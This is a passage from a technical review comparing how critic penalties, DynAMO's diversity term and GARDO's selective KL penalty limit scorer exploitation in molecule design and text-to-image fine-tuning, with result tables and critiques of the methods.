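| Gradient ascent | −5.4 ± 1.4 | −5.1 ± 1.7 |
| With the critic (GAGA) | −68.6 ± 109.8 | 14.1 ± 25.0 |

With one molecule tested, GABO's lead of 74 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real despite the wide spreads. With 128 tested, plain Bayesian optimisation was slightly ahead, though chance could explain the difference.

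Plain Bayesian optimisation evidently found excellent molecules but often ranked poor ones above them. The true scores of all 2,048 molecules had a similar distribution with and without the critic. The critic improved the ranking, because penalised scores tracked true scores more closely than plain scores did. If this also holds for images, the strength of the realism term matters most when nobody will look at the candidates, and much less when a person can pick from 128 of them.

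Gradient ascent did worse with the critic than without it when only one molecule was tested, but better when 128 were tested. Adjusting the critic's strength wouldn't have corrected the one-molecule result, because fixed strengths from 0.25 to 4 gave averages between −70 and −85.

Retraining the critic during the search also had mixed effects. With one design tested, it improved GABO's results on five of the eight tasks, including molecules, where the true score rose from −55.6 to 21.3. But GAGA's best-of-128 score on molecules fell from 50.2 when the critic trained only once to 14.1 when it kept training. Yao and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent stays in one region, so the critic hardly changes. That would explain equal results, but these differ by 36 points.

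### Adding a term for diversity

A limit that applies to each design separately can't preserve variety, because all 128 designs could be near-copies of one that passes. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025), in *Diversity By Design*, therefore limit the critic's average over all the generated designs and add a second term. Their method, DynAMO, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)] - \frac{\beta}{\tau}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^{\tau}),$$

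where $q$ is the distribution of generated designs. The reference distribution $p^{\tau}$ gives each design in the dataset a weight proportional to $e^{\tau y}$, where $y$ is its known value. A large $\tau$ favours the best designs, and $\tau = 0$ treats all of them equally.

They set $\beta = \tau = 1$ for every task. The values $y$ run from 0 to 1 over the full dataset, and without the critic's limit the optimum is proportional to $p^{\tau}e^{f}$. If the scorer is accurate, the best design is therefore only $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as common as the worst, so these settings strongly favour variety.

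DynAMO finds the critic's strength $\lambda$ by maximising a formula that never exceeds $g(\lambda)$:

$$\beta\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda c(x)-1}\big]\Big),$$

with both averages over $p^{\tau}$. The formula has a single peak, so no grid search is necessary. It also leaves out the score, so adding 100 to every score no longer affects the strength. However, the critic has no natural zero either. If it outputs 1 for every reference design, the formula gives $\lambda = 1$, and if it outputs 10, the formula gives $\lambda = 0.1$. Adding a constant to the critic doesn't change the limit itself, so the strength shouldn't depend on it. DynAMO solves the simplified formula exactly, but this isn't an exact solution of the original problem.

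The table compares plain searches, searches with the 2024 critic method and searches with DynAMO, with results averaged over six tasks. Quality is the best score among 128 designs minus the best score in the dataset. Diversity is the average difference between pairs of designs, minus the same average for the dataset. CMA-ES and CoSyNE are evolutionary searches, which repeatedly vary and select designs.

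| Search | Quality: plain | Quality: critic | Quality: DynAMO | Diversity: plain | Diversity: critic | Diversity: DynAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.8 | 10.5 | 14.2 | −53.2 | −52.1 | 27.8 |
| Adam (gradient method) | 0.5 | 8.6 | 14.5 | −52.4 | −51.9 | 35.7 |
| CMA-ES | 14.4 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 55.2 |
| CoSyNE | −0.6 | 5.0 | 12.3 | −52.1 | −53.6 | −20.7 |
| Bayesian, expected improvement | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 47.1 | 30.0 | 74.2 |
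| Bayesian, upper confidence bound | 19.4 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 43.5 | 30.3 | 59.4 |

The critic alone improved quality with all six searches, but it clearly improved diversity with only one and reduced it with both Bayesian searches. DynAMO improved both measures with every search.

DynAMO's diversity scores are surprisingly high, though. It reached 74, while a set of designs that matched the dataset's variety would score about 0. Designs scattered at random could also differ a lot from one another, so a high score doesn't show that the variety is useful. Yao, Gee and Bastani acknowledge that the median of DynAMO's 128 designs compares less well with other methods, but they argue that the best design matters more. That is reasonable when someone will test all 128, but less so for an image generator, whose users mostly receive typical outputs.

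### Penalising only doubtful images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, varies the strength from image to image. A KL penalty on every image also holds back images that the scorer rates correctly, so GARDO penalises only those whose scores look suspicious. It computes an image's win rate, the share of the batch that it beats, on the training reward $S$, on Aesthetic Score $A$ and on ImageReward $I$. The image's uncertainty is

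$$U = w_S - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_A + w_I).$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, 50% on Aesthetic Score and 40% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.50. At first, only the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty get a KL penalty, with a strength of 0.04.

This selection has two weaknesses. Win rates compare images only within a batch, so if every image is equally oversaturated, the win rates won't reveal it. Aesthetic Score is also a doubtful check on distortion, as the test on 202 pairs showed.

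During training, the share of penalised images grows by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value in a recent window of 20, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is below all of them. But without ties, the average win rate is the same for every scorer, so the average uncertainty is always zero. The rule therefore responds only to ties, such as several images with perfect text, and not to exploitation. GAPT's threshold for retraining its discriminator was more informative because it used a reward that rises when the generator fools the discriminator.

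GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 steps if it hasn't. If the penalty applied to all images, 20 full stages at strength 0.04 would in theory give the same result as a single stage at 0.002, as with the resets in the language-model experiment. Resetting the reference is therefore partly a way of lowering the strength over time.

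A third part of GARDO encourages variety. When an image scores above its group's average, the method multiplies its advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, so near-duplicates get only a small advantage.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval. The penalised runs and GARDO also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but that change alone made only a small difference.

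| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| KL of 0.01 on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

PickScore, HPSv3 and CLIPScore are held-out scorers here, but Aesthetic Score and ImageReward aren't, because they help determine which images are penalised. The diversity measure uses the same image features as the variety term, so it isn't independent either.

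GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and recovered most of the lost PickScore and HPSv3, though these two scores stayed slightly below the untuned model's. Training with the ordinary KL penalty gave higher predicted preference than GARDO, but the resulting model placed far fewer objects correctly. Which method is better depends on how much users care about getting exactly the objects they asked for.

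It isn't clear how much the selection contributes. A strength of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image, less than half the strength of the ordinary penalty in the table. A run with 0.004 on every image, or 0.04 on a random tenth, would show whether it matters which images GARDO penalises. The GARDO paper reports neither run, and it always combines the selection with the changing reference model.

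A strong penalty can limit how much a model improves during training. In a counting task, models trained on prompts for one to nine objects, on which the untuned model's accuracy was 28%. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 41% with an ordinary KL penalty of 0.04, 56% with 0.01 and 77% with none. GARDO also reached 77%. On prompts for ten objects, which weren't in the training data, accuracy was 38% with GARDO, 28% without a penalty and 9% with a penalty of 0.04.

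The best strength also depends on how long training lasts. With a KL penalty of 0.04 in DiffusionNFT, another training method, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, while PickScore fell from 22.54, above the untuned model's score, to 21.96, below it. A strength that looks safe in a short trial can therefore be too weak for the full run. GARDO did better here than on the main task, with 0.95 on GenEval and 22.59 on PickScore after 400 steps, but diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6.

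Only one test used a learned preference score as the reward, training FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2. He et al. report that GARDO did better on held-out scorers than ordinary Flow-GRPO and the untuned model, and that Flow-GRPO added unnecessary detail to its images. None of these experiments included human ratings.
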